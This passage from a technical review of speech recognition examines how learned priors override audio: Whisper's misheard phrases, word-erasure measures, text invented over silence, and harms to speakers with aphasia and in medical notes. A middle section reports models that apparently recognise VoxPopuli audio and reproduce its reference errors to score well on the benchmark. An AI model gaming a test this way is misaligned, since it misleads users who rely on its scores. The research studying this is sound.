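| Whisper medium | 8.4 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| Whisper small | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.4 |
| Whisper base | 8.4 | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| Whisper tiny | 8.9 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
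| wav2vec2 (CTC) | 4.7 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Whisper's confusions mostly increase with noise, as Bayes' rule predicts. They do not increase steadily with model size.

The comparison with the CTC model is weaker than it looks. On clean audio, 8.4% is 16 clips and 4.7% is 9, a difference of seven clips in one synthetic voice. At 5 dB, the CTC model confused slightly more phrases than the largest Whisper. At −5 dB it confused only one, but Kang attributes this to the model failing so badly that its output no longer resembled either phrase. The CTC model therefore provides no usable baseline at −5 dB, where Whisper's rates are highest.

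The overall rates also depend on which pairs Kang included. Of the 190 pairs, 74 are "dissimilar" by the benchmark's measure of phonetic distance, and these almost never caused confusion. Whisper's confusion rate on the 100 most similar pairs was 14% to 28%, depending on the noise.

Kang argues that because no two phrases in a pair sound exactly alike, every confusion is a case of the prior overriding the evidence. This is true in one sense, but it doesn't mean that the recogniser gave the prior too much weight. When the sound favours the mondegreen only weakly, the familiar phrase can still be the better guess. Identifying an overweighted prior would require knowing how strongly each noisy clip favours each phrase. Kang also defines the reverse test, in which the recogniser hears the familiar phrase and might write the mondegreen, but gives no results for it. Without them, it is hard to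 tell whether the recogniser is pulled towards familiar phrases or mishears in both directions.

### A preference that rarely reaches the transcript

Kang's second measure uses teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed text and recording the probability it gives each token. When played a clean recording of the mondegreen, the four Whisper models tested gave the familiar phrase a higher probability than the mondegreen in 72% to 80% of pairs. This bias seems far more common than actual confusions, which Whisper made on 8% or 9% of phrases. Kang interprets it as a pull toward the familiar phrase that often does not yet change the output.

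The size of the probability gaps makes that explanation doubtful. The smallest of the four average gaps, for large-v3, was 8.4 in log-probability, which makes the familiar phrase more than 4,000 times as likely as the mondegreen. Kang used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. It can miss the most probable phrase overall, but it should not often produce a phrase that the model scores as thousands of times less likely than its rival. The 72% figure corresponds to 137 pairs, so at least 21 of them must be dissimilar pairs, where the transcripts showed almost no confusion.

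One possible cause is formatting. If the supplied text lacks a capital letter or comma that Whisper would have written, Whisper can give it a very low probability even when the words are right. Another possible cause is that many outputs matched neither phrase exactly. Either way, the 72% to 80% range is not an estimate of how often the prior determines what Whisper writes.

Kang also tried to remove the prior by switching off a setting that gives the decoder the text of the previous segment. The confusion rates stayed the same. Kang concludes that the prior is spread through the model's attention weights, and that this challenges internal language-model estimation, which treats the prior as separable. But Kang's clips are single phrases with no previous segment, so switching off the setting removed nothing. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Whisper*, which Kang used, describes the setting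 as relevant only to long-form transcription. Kang acknowledges that it affects only context from earlier segments, and that a proper control would need a CTC version of Whisper, which does not exist.

### Erasing the sound of one word

A count of confusions misses correct words, which a prior can also produce. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a correct word depends on its own sound. They used an alignment program to find where each word starts and ends, then replaced only one word with silence. They used teacher forcing to compare the word's probability with and without its sound.

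They call the result the Acoustic Evidence Contribution, or AEC. If X is the original recording and X′ is the edited one, then for a single word

AEC = average over the word's tokens of [log P(token | preceding text, X) − log P(token | preceding text, X′)]

For a phrase, Sailor and colleagues average the AEC of its words. An AEC of 0 means that removing the sound made no difference. They count the contribution as high if the AEC is above the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. For a word with one token, this means that the sound more than doubled the word's probability.

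Suppose a speaker says "we'll decide on Thursday, at the end of the day", and the model treats "Thursday" and "of" as one token each. It gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.90 with the full recording and 0.03 with that word silenced. The ratio is 30, so AEC is 3.4 and the contribution is high. For "of", the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.90. The ratio is 1.09 and AEC is 0.09, so the contribution is low. Both words are correct in the transcript, but the model could have written "of" without the audio for that word.

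The threshold is harder for some words to pass than for others. A one-token word that already has a probability of 0.5 without its sound can never pass, because no probability can exceed 1. Longer words can fail because the effect of the sound is averaged over their tokens. If the sound triples the probability of a word's first token and leaves the second unchanged, the geometric mean of the two factors is only about 1.7.

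Sailor and colleagues tested six systems on TED talks, meetings and audiobooks. Averaged over the three sources, the share of correctly transcribed single words with a low contribution ranged from 33% for Audio Flamingo Next to 49% for MERaLiON-3, with Whisper at 36%. The researchers chose one target word per recording and reserved only 15% of the draws for function words such as "of" and "the", so the sample does not represent all the words people say. Function words are common in ordinary speech and often easy to guess, which means the share there could be higher.

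To test whether the measure predicts transcripts, the researchers let each system transcribe the edited recordings freely. They took the targets that the system had originally transcribed correctly, ranked them by AEC, and divided them into fifths. In the lowest fifth, 76% to 83% of targets, depending on the source, still appeared in the transcript after their sound was removed, compared with about 1% in the highest fifth. Removing a target's sound had a local effect on AEC, pushing it above the threshold for 70% of the targets but only 1.3% of untouched words at least two words away.

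Word error rate does not reflect these differences. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average error rate of the six systems, 5.2%, but the second-highest share of low-contribution words, 44%. Across the 18 combinations of system and source, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship. A system can have a low error rate because it recognizes words accurately from the audio, because its prior predicts them accurately, or both.

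### What a low contribution leaves open

A low AEC shows that the model did not need the sound inside the marked interval, but as Sailor and colleagues point out, it does not show that the word came from linguistic context alone. Speech sounds overlap, so the end of one word can carry traces of the next, and the alignment program can place a boundary slightly too early or too late. The encoder also processes the whole recording, including what comes after the gap. If someone says "she poured the tea and added milk" and the researchers silence "tea", the model can still use the sound of "added milk", even though teacher forcing gives the decoder only the words before the gap.

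Guesses from context may also originate in the encoder. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) used synthetic clips in which a word sounded different from the one its context suggested. Whisper made errors that followed the context on 153 clips, and Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM, did so on 251. The researchers then replaced the output of individual parts of each network with the output those parts produced for disruptive audio such as white noise. Doing this to parts of the encoder made the models transcribe the actual sound more accurately. This suggests the encoder was already shaping the sound towards likely words before the decoder wrote anything.

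Erasing a word is also different from replacing it with an unexpected one. A model that writes "tea" over a gap might still write "paint" when the speaker clearly says "she poured the paint". Its prior would then be filling in missing evidence, not overriding evidence that is present. The 33% to 49% figure measures how often a word's own sound was largely redundant, not how often a model would ignore clear speech that went against its expectations.

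### Reproducing a benchmark's errors

Because of mistakes in public test sets, some real recordings have reference transcripts that contradict the audio. In one clip from VoxPopuli, a widely used benchmark of European Parliament speeches, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President". The reference leaves out "Thank you", so a recogniser loses marks for transcribing those words correctly.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), a study from the voice-AI company Hume AI, tested whether 11 open models reproduce such errors. The researchers looked for errors by comparing the references with the output of four recognisers and flagging each point where all four made the same correction. They found 1,113 likely errors, in 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. Human annotators had made 93% of the same corrections in the part of the data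 they checked.

The six models with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors. The other five reproduced 10% or less, and Whisper large-v3 only 2%. Every model reproduced a larger share of the errors that human annotators had marked, with Cohere Transcribe at 52% and Whisper at 8%, but the ranking was nearly the same.

Whisper's low rate hurts its score on uncorrected transcripts. *AA-WER v2.0* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) corrected VoxPopuli transcripts by hand, which lowered models' word error rates by 3.5 percentage points on average and Whisper large-v3's by 5.1. About 3% of the words in the original transcripts are wrong, so a model can score below about 3% on the uncorrected test only by reproducing some of the errors.

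An ordinary language prior could explain some of this. For example, a speaker says "return to Geneva format" but the reference has "return to the Geneva format", and a recogniser with a strong prior towards standard grammar might also add "the".

Lebryk and colleagues therefore also silenced numbers, which are hard to guess from the surrounding text, so a faithful recogniser should rarely write the exact number. On LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook recordings, the top models recovered up to about 40% of the silenced numbers. On VoxPopuli, Cohere Transcribe recovered 27% overall and 36% of the numbers that were hardest for the models to predict without audio. That subset has only 62 numbers, so the estimate is rough, but easy guesses cannot explain the 36% rate.

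Their remaining test uses alternative spellings that sound identical. VoxPopuli writes "Mr" where LibriSpeech writes "Mister", and LibriSpeech itself contains both "anyone" and the older "any one". For each spelling in a pair, the researchers measured how often a model matched the reference, then took the lower of the two rates as its score. A model that always uses one spelling scores 0%, and one that chooses at random should score about 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight did so on "anyone" and "any one". The wording of a parliamentary speech or an old novel could also suggest which spelling to use, so these scores alone do not show that the models were responding to the sound.

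### The same sentence in another voice

Changing the voice while keeping the words the same separates the two explanations. An ordinary language prior depends only on text, so it should have the same effect whoever speaks. The earlier benchmark *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) used this idea in a preliminary test that compared a generic synthetic voice with one matched to the original speaker.

Lebryk and colleagues extended the comparison with recordings that no model could have trained on. They collected European Parliament speeches from June 2026, after every model's training data ended, and audiobooks by 14 readers who had only recently started recording. They then used a text-to-speech model to produce the same sentences in generic voices and in cloned voices of both the benchmark speakers and the new speakers.

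*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird) lists what each model wrote for the "Thank you, Mr President" clip. Six of the 11 models dropped "Thank you" from the original recording, and five dropped it when a clone of the same speaker's voice read the sentence. Only Phi-4 dropped it when the voice was a clone of a new parliamentary speaker's, and no model dropped it when the voice was generic.

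For the silenced numbers, the researchers measured how much the rest of the recording helped. They call this measure the audio lift. If r is the reference text for the silenced number and X is the recording with that number removed, then

audio lift = [log P(r | X) − log P(r | silence)] / number of characters in r

Both probabilities also depend on the preceding transcript. AEC compares a recording with a copy that lacks one word, whereas audio lift compares a recording with silence. Silence makes some models likely to end the transcript. Moonshine, for example, gave that option a 76% probability. The researchers excluded it from both probabilities because it would otherwise lower the probability given silence and exaggerate the lift.

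Words spoken after the gap can help identify a number, so a positive lift is not suspicious in itself. But the lift also varied with the voice. For Cohere Transcribe, the average fell from 1.52 on the original recordings to 1.26 in cloned voices of benchmark speakers, 0.92 in cloned voices of new speakers and 0.54 in a generic voice. For a four-character number such as "2011", a lift of 1.52 means that the surrounding audio made the correct number about 440 times as likely as silence did. At 0.54, the factor is about 9. The later words cannot explain this difference, because the sentences were identical.

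Whisper's lift rose from 0.70 on the original recordings to 1.01 in the generic voice, so synthetic speech did not lower the lift for every model. The lift dropped clearly for Canary-Qwen, Higgs Audio and Phi-4, though less than for Cohere. Granite showed no clear drop, even though it reproduced 21% of the reference errors.

Results on the new parliamentary recordings themselves, rather than clones, are less consistent. Cohere reproduced 30% of the reference errors in VoxPopuli and 12% in the new recordings, but Phi-4 stayed at 19% and Kimi-Audio rose from 3% to 14%. The two sets contain different sentences and different errors, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the voice. The gap between models is much smaller on the new recordings, where the six models with high rates on VoxPopuli reproduced 12% to 19% of the errors and the other five reproduced 7% to 14%.

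### A prior that depends on the sound

In these experiments, the audio triggers the override. The model appears to identify the dataset from the acoustics of a recording, then apply a prior it has learned for that dataset's transcripts. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts regularly omit the opening "thank you", so a model that recognises the sound of VoxPopuli can predict that the words will be missing from the reference even when they are clearly audible.

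If training rewards a match with the reference transcript, this is a good prediction, and it is an error only for someone who wants to know what the speaker said. The subtitle credits that Whisper writes over silence may have a similar origin. Methods that expose a model's prior by removing the audio, such as internal language-model estimation, are limited here because they also remove the cue that activates this prior.

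Lebryk and colleagues tested the role of the cue by changing the audio around each error. They cut clips down to the few words around the error, or added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end. They also altered the encoder directly. They first made two versions of 22 of the new parliamentary clips, one followed by VoxPopuli audio and the other by an audiobook. They then averaged the difference between the encoder's vectors for the shared part of each pair to get a direction that represents the influence of VoxPopuli audio. Finally, they removed that direction from one layer of the encoder while the model transcribed the original benchmark clips.

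The table gives the percentage of reference errors that each model reproduced. A dash means that the researchers reported no result.

| Model | Full clip | Cut to nearby words | Conversation added | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21 | 12 | 3 | – |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
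| Parakeet | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | – |

Adding conversation removed most of the errors in five of the six models with high rates, even though the disputed words were unchanged. Adding VoxPopuli audio to sentences in the new speakers' cloned voices instead raised the reproduction rate of the same five models by 4 to 10 percentage points more than a control recording did.

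Removing the direction also cut word error rate by 25% to 40% when measured against the corrected transcripts, but raised it when measured against the original references. The benchmark therefore penalised a change that made the transcripts more accurate. Adding the direction to recordings in a generic voice had a smaller effect, raising Canary-Qwen's reproduction rate from 1% to 11% and Cohere's from 2% to 7%. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

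The method did not work on every model. Phi-4 responded to added conversation but not to the change in its encoder, which suggests that its decoder has more influence on the output. A further experiment on Cohere, Granite and Canary-Qwen showed that both the encoder and the decoder were involved. The researchers replaced the encoder's vectors for the disputed words with vectors it had produced when it processed those words in isolation. This removed words that the models had wrongly added but never restored words that they had wrongly left out, which the decoder omitted even though it had an accurate representation of them.

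The translation results suggest more directly that the models had the missing words available. When asked to transcribe clips that open with an audible "thank you, Mr President", Phi-4 and Granite left out the phrase every time. When asked to translate the same audio into Spanish, Phi-4 included it in 61% of cases and Granite in 39%.

How the models acquired this behaviour is unclear. Overlap between speakers in the training and test sets does not explain it. In Hugging Face's version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, but the models with high rates reproduced 22% of errors for those speakers and 26% for the others. Lebryk and colleagues suggest that developers may have used benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, or that test data may have leaked into training. They also note that most of the models with high rates trained on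 less than a million hours of audio, whereas Qwen3-ASR, which rarely showed the behaviour, trained on 40 million. This is only a hint that more varied data helps, because there are so few models and they differ in many other ways.

The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, now includes private test sets, which developers cannot tune their models to directly. It added them because, as Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* explains, the openness and standardisation that make a benchmark useful also make it easier to optimise for. The leaderboard also has a new "Benchmark fitting" tab, which shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's errors and switches spelling to suit the dataset.

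## What does a recogniser write when nobody is speaking?

Any words a recogniser writes for a recording without speech are invented, whereas with ordinary speech it takes careful experiments to work out which words came from the sound. In their 2025 study, Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech. About 84% came from AudioSet, a collection of short YouTube clips labelled by the sounds in them. The researchers removed every clip whose labels suggested speech or singing, and all music, because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They also added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise.

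Whisper wrote words for 121,378 of the clips, or 40.3%. About 9% of those outputs contained looping, which the researchers removed before counting phrases.

### A small stock of phrases

Two phrases make up about 35% of everything Whisper wrote. The table shows the six most common outputs and three rarer ones.

| Text | Share of outputs (%) |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8 |
| thanks for watching | 10.3 |
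| so | 3.8 |
| thank you for watching | 2.6 |
| the | 2.5 |
| you | 2.2 |
| i'm not sure what i'm doing here | 0.5 |
| meow | 0.5 |
| subtitles by the amara.org community | 0.5 |

Whisper produced 41,231 different texts. Only 1,270 of them appeared more than once, but those account for 67% of the cases. A list of stock phrases therefore covers most cases, but the other third are texts that Whisper wrote only once.

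Some outputs do reflect the sound. Whisper often wrote words such as "bark" or "woof" for animal noises, which are reasonable descriptions of the audio even though they are wrong as transcripts of speech. The type of sound had only a modest effect on how often Whisper wrote something, with rates ranging from 31% for background and environmental sound to 49% for sounds whose source is hard to identify.

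### Very short and very long clips

To test the effect of length, Barański and colleagues cut 200 of the clips or joined them end to end to reach set durations. The last column gives the share of outputs that were among the 30 most common texts from the main experiment.

| Length (seconds) | Clips with words (%) | Outputs among the 30 most common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1 | 84.2 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 47.1 |
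| 20 | 27.4 | 47.5 |
| 30 | 62.3 | 84.6 |

Whisper pads shorter clips to 30 seconds, so a one-second clip reaches the model with 29 seconds of blank audio after it. Very short clips produce many stock phrases, possibly because of this padding, but 30-second clips produce just as many with no padding.

The 11.6% figure doesn't apply to ten-second clips in general, because the 200 clips behind it were not typical. At their original lengths, they produced words 70.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the full collection. In a separate test on 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips, Whisper wrote words on about 41%. Length clearly changes the output for a given sound, but the exact relationship between length and rate may be specific to these clips.

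Adding non-speech sound around real speech has a similar effect. The researchers took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added non-speech sound before the speech, after it or both. They counted only loops and phrases from a list of known inventions, so they would have missed any new ones. They found such errors in 0.3% of transcripts with one-second additions, 11.9% with ten-second additions and 44.5% with 30-second additions, and most of these errors involved looping.

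### Why published rates differ so much

Zolkepli tested three unmodified versions of Whisper in 2026 and found much higher rates. The table gives the percentage of clips on which each version wrote words.

| Audio | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (faint room noise) | 42 | 85.7 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Music | 600 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Other non-speech sound | 1,168 | 98.8 | 89.9 | 80.7 |

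All three versions wrote at least a punctuation mark on every clip. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a third measurement, a rate of 86.9% for large-v3 on its own non-speech test set. Published rates for the same model on non-speech audio therefore range from 40% to 100%.

Published rates differ partly because researchers count different things. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* counts any text. Counting a lone full stop as text raises large-v3's rate on Zolkepli's silent clips from 61.9% to 100%. Zolkepli writes that the choice of whether to count punctuation makes published rates differ by more than a factor of ten, but in Zolkepli's own results for unmodified models it changes the rate by a factor of at most 1.7. It also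 cannot explain the gap between 40.3% and 89.9%, because both figures exclude punctuation.

Decoding settings probably explain more. Zolkepli let the model detect the language, while Barański and colleagues fixed it as English. They also ran OpenAI's software with most settings at their defaults, which include a rule for discarding text when a segment looks silent. Radford and colleagues describe the rule as combining a high probability for the no-speech token with a low average probability for the words. Zolkepli's models produced text for every clip, which suggests that no such rule was active, since it would have blanked at least a few transcripts.

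The audio also differs. Zolkepli's non-speech sounds come from a collection that supplied only about a tenth of Barański and colleagues' clips. Some of the music may contain singing, so some of the transcribed words could be correct. The silent set is so small that one clip changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points. Zolkepli also reports that Whisper wrote words on nearly all of 4,421 real recordings without speech, but these came from a pool selected because a model had failed on them, so the result provides little evidence of how often Whisper fails on ordinary recordings. Separating the effects of settings and audio would require running the same clips under both sets of settings.

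Newer recognisers also write text when the audio is only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered-speech recognition, tested several on a set of noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. These rates are not directly comparable with Whisper's because the recordings differ.

### Where the phrases come from

The wording points strongly to video captions. Whisper wrote the credit line of Amara, a service that volunteers use to subtitle online videos, on more than 500 clips, though a model is very unlikely to compose that line by chance. Barański and colleagues scored the outputs with a simple language model of Wikipedia text, which gave the credit a log-probability of −31, compared with −7 for "the". Whisper also wrote "thanks for watching" four times as often as "the", which no prior based on general English would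 predict.

There is less direct evidence about the training data. Radford and colleagues say they collected 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, but they do not name the websites. Koenecke and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4, but that happened after Whisper was built and does not show what Whisper itself learned from. The idea that Whisper learned from captions is an inference from the phrases themselves, though a well-supported one.

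It is less certain why Whisper writes these phrases during silence. The commenter on its bug tracker blamed subtitle credits over closing music, and the way OpenAI built the training data could have let such examples in. Radford and colleagues paired each 30-second segment with the part of the transcript that fell within it. Their automatic filters screened for machine-made transcripts and transcripts in the wrong language, so a credit typed by a person in the right language would pass both. When the researchers inspected the data by hand, they found many misaligned and partial transcripts and removed the worst sources, but they do not report how many such pairs remained.

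The closest thing to a demonstration is that OpenAI got rid of invented speaker names by briefly training the model on transcripts without them. An equivalent test for silence would be to remove the credits from the training data and check whether Whisper still writes them.

Whisper may also write text during silence because it was trained on too few examples with an empty transcript, since OpenAI sampled segments without speech at a reduced rate. Radford and colleagues did not test whether this had an effect. Developers have since trained versions of Whisper on more non-speech audio, which made them write much less when nobody is speaking. This supports the idea but doesn't prove that the shortage was the original cause.

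### Why speech datasets hide the problem

Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on several public datasets and kept two kinds of failure: a token repeated at least six times in a row, and words written where a separate voice activity detector (VAD) found no speech. The share of failing clips varied greatly.

| Dataset | Content | Failing clips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70 |
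| AMI | Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 2.94 |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41 |
| Earnings-22 | Company conference calls | 0.39 |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05 |

Zolkepli attributes the gap between AudioSet and GigaSpeech to how the datasets were cut, since both include YouTube audio. GigaSpeech keeps the parts where someone is talking and discards the rest, which is where the failures occur. This is very likely part of the explanation, because clips with no silence cannot be used to test what a model does with silence. But the datasets also differ in what was collected. AudioSet is meant to represent all kinds of sounds, so even before cutting, it would contain much more non-speech audio than a typical podcast. Comparing the same recordings before and after cutting would show how much the cutting matters. Whatever the cause, a developer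 who tests only on datasets like GigaSpeech will conclude that the problem is rare.

Zolkepli also argues that Whisper passes the fault on to other models. Developers often run Whisper on unlabelled audio and train a smaller or newer model, the student, on the transcripts. They first filter out transcripts that look wrong. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper were made this way, as was Granary, the dataset used to train NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. Zolkepli argues that this filtering leaves the student with no examples of music paired with an empty transcript, so it inherits Whisper's prior.

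Although the filtering is documented, the inheritance is still a hypothesis. Zolkepli did not measure any of these students, and other evidence is mixed. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that Distil-Whisper is less prone to hallucination than the original on long recordings. Canary-1B-v2's developers added non-speech audio to its training specifically to reduce hallucinations, so that student saw examples with an empty transcript.

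### Speakers who pause

Long pauses are common in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Koenecke and colleagues tested whether Whisper invents more text for these speakers. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through OpenAI's service, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group.

To find invented text, they transcribed each segment twice, looked for transcripts that changed between runs and were longer than the reference, and checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that is identical in both runs, and stock phrases seem the most likely to repeat.

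Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the affected transcripts to be harmful. Some included made-up violence, such as a "blood-soaked stroller" that Whisper added after correctly transcribing a sentence about firefighters rescuing a father and a cat. Others contained made-up names, family relationships, illnesses or website addresses. When one speaker trailed off after saying that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added a message thanking the audience for watching.

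The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, a statistically significant difference. Pauses and other non-vocal stretches took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the control recordings. In the researchers' regression model, a 26-percentage-point increase in the non-vocal share, equal to the gap between the two groups, is associated with about 28% higher odds of invented text, other things being equal. Aphasia itself had no statistically significant effect once the model accounted for pauses, number of words and demographics.

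A follow-up by Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, suggests a larger gap between speakers with aphasia and controls. The researchers tested six commercial services on longer segments from the same archive and confirmed 56 inventions by Whisper, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia. Inventions appeared in at least 1.2% of the aphasia segments and 0.2% of the control segments. Here the odds of an invention were still about 4.5 times as high for speakers with aphasia after they accounted for pauses and background noise, so pauses may explain only part of the gap.

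The transcripts in the follow-up date from October 2023, and Whisper has changed since. When Koenecke and colleagues reran their 187 segments that December, only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because 125 of the segments had produced invented text in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute the drop to an update OpenAI made in late November.

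In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) tested their modified version of Whisper on the same recordings. It produced no harmful inventions, though it looped on 10 recordings. Among other changes, they had made 1% of its training examples pure noise with an empty transcript.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text from five rival companies' recognisers and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they compared the recognisers on the 187 segments where Whisper had failed, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. Mei and colleagues also found invented text only from Whisper in a wider test, which makes the conclusion more convincing for 2023. Newer recognisers from other companies often write text over noise, so the conclusion no longer holds.

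### Errors in medical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and write the notes. Schellmann (2024) and a colleague at the Associated Press reported on the text Whisper invents and its use in hospitals. According to Mei and colleagues, the investigation found that Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million medical visits. That figure counts the visits exposed to this risk, not the errors.

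In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported that most of the AI scribes the province had approved for its doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes (OECD, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations*, 2026). Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) explains that the auditor reviewed tests based on two simulated consultations. The auditor warned that the errors could lead to inadequate or harmful treatment.

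These findings do not establish that speech recognition was at fault, because a scribe first transcribes the conversation and then summarises it, and either step can add something nobody said. An auditor would need the intermediate transcript as well as the finished note to tell which step did.

### Noise and unfamiliar speech

Whisper also invents text when someone is speaking but the recording is unlike the material it handles well. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Hallucination Error Rate (HER) to measure this. A language model, GPT-4o mini, is given the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, and classifies the output as a hallucination, another kind of error or correct. HER is the percentage of clips it labels as hallucinations.

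The results for Whisper large-v3 show how WER can hide the difference. Each row is based on up to 1,000 clips.

| Speech | WER (%) | HER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Medical consultations | 19.2 | 4.5 |
| Court hearings | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| Meetings | 23.4 | 10.1 |
| Air traffic control | 65.3 | 17.6 |

Transcripts of medical consultations and court hearings have almost the same word error rate, but the judge scoring them found more than three times as many hallucinations in the court transcripts. The error rate for air traffic control is very high partly because controllers read numbers digit by digit, and Whisper's "23" counts as an error when the reference has "two three".

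Atwany and colleagues estimated how unfamiliar each kind of speech was by comparing a model's average internal vectors for that speech with those for audiobooks. HER rose with the distance between the averages, with a correlation of 0.91. Poor sound and overlapping voices may also raise HER, since both tend to be more common in court and meeting recordings than in audiobooks.

The researchers therefore also distorted recordings directly. For Whisper and SeamlessM4T, another recogniser with a text-writing decoder, adding white noise raised HER by roughly 142%, and changing the pitch or speed raised it by roughly 242%. Mild noise had much less effect. Large-v3's HER was 0.4% on a noisy version of the audiobooks and 0.3% on the originals.

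HER depends heavily on the judge, which is given the two texts but not the audio. One recogniser turned "probably i i had asthma" into "What about Erasmus?". Both the judge and the human annotators labelled this a hallucination, although "Erasmus" sounds enough like "asthma" that it could be a mishearing. On recordings with noise designed to mislead recognisers, the judge labelled 96.5% of wav2vec2's outputs as hallucinations. As a CTC model, wav2vec2 tends to produce garbled spelling, so many of these outputs were probably unreadable rather than hallucinated.

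Human annotators agreed with each other on 71% of cases and with the judge on 60%. Most of the transcripts in this comparison had a WER above 60%, so it does not show how reliable the judge is on nearly correct transcripts, where an invented sentence is easiest to miss.

HER also gives some indirect evidence on whether student models inherit Whisper's tendency to invent text. The student model distil-large-v2 had a lower HER than Whisper large-v2 on six of the 13 test sets, a higher one on six and the same on one. But these recordings all contain speech, so they do not test what the student writes during silence.

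Larger models did better on speech. On court hearings, HER was 31.6% for the smallest Whisper and 15.4% for large-v3. But on audio without speech, Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper small produced invented text on 72.6% of clips and large-v3 on 86.9%. A larger model may transcribe difficult speech better and still be more likely to produce text when there is none, although comparing two models is not enough to establish that size is the reason.

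## How do decoding choices shift the balance?

A trained recogniser only supplies probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule turns them into a transcript, so the same model can produce an empty transcript under one rule and a sentence under another.

Suppose a recording is silent, and the decoder assigns a probability of 0.30 to stopping at once and 0.05 to each of 14 possible first words. Stopping is the most likely choice, so greedy decoding always leaves the transcript empty. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it writes at least one word in 70% of runs.

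That is sampling at a temperature of 1. For another temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, it squares them, giving 0.09 for stopping and 14 × 0.0025 = 0.035 for all the words together. After rescaling, the decoder writes something in 28% of runs. By convention, a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

Now suppose the decoder gives 0.40 to "Thank" and spreads 0.30 over the other words. The probability of stopping is still 0.30, so sampling at temperature 1 still writes something in 70% of runs. But greedy decoding now writes "Thank" every time. Greedy decoding therefore produces text more often from a model that concentrates probability on a few phrases than from one that has the same probability of stopping but spreads the rest over many words.

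Beam search can correct this, because it compares whole transcripts. If "Thank" has a probability of 0.40, split evenly between "thank you" and "thank you for watching", each phrase has a probability of 0.20, and the empty transcript is the most probable at 0.30. If stopping is the most likely first token, the empty transcript is always the most probable, because no transcript can be more probable than its first token.

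### Software that forbids an immediate stop

Some programs do not let the decoder stop at the first step. Hugging Face's documented defaults for its version of Whisper block a blank space and the end-of-text token at the start of a transcript. CTranslate2, another program for running Whisper, also suppresses blank outputs by default, according to OpenNMT's documentation. With stopping blocked, the 0.70 in the example rescales to 1, and every decoding rule produces some text.

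This could explain why the unmodified models in Zolkepli's tests wrote at least a punctuation mark on every clip without speech. Zolkepli does not say whether the block was active. A fine-tuned version of Whisper in the same tests left 83% of the silent clips completely blank, which counts against this explanation unless that version came with different settings.

The language setting can also affect the output. A developer proposing a change to whisper.cpp, a reimplementation of Whisper, reports on GitHub that a silent file produces a "blank audio" marker when the program detects the language itself, but "[Música]" when the user sets the language to Spanish. The Arabic translation credit also appeared when users set the language by hand.

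### When a wider search makes things worse

Barański and colleagues tested several settings on speech with added non-speech sound. They detected hallucinations in 19.5% of files with a beam size of 1 (greedy decoding) and in 28.2% with a beam size of 5.

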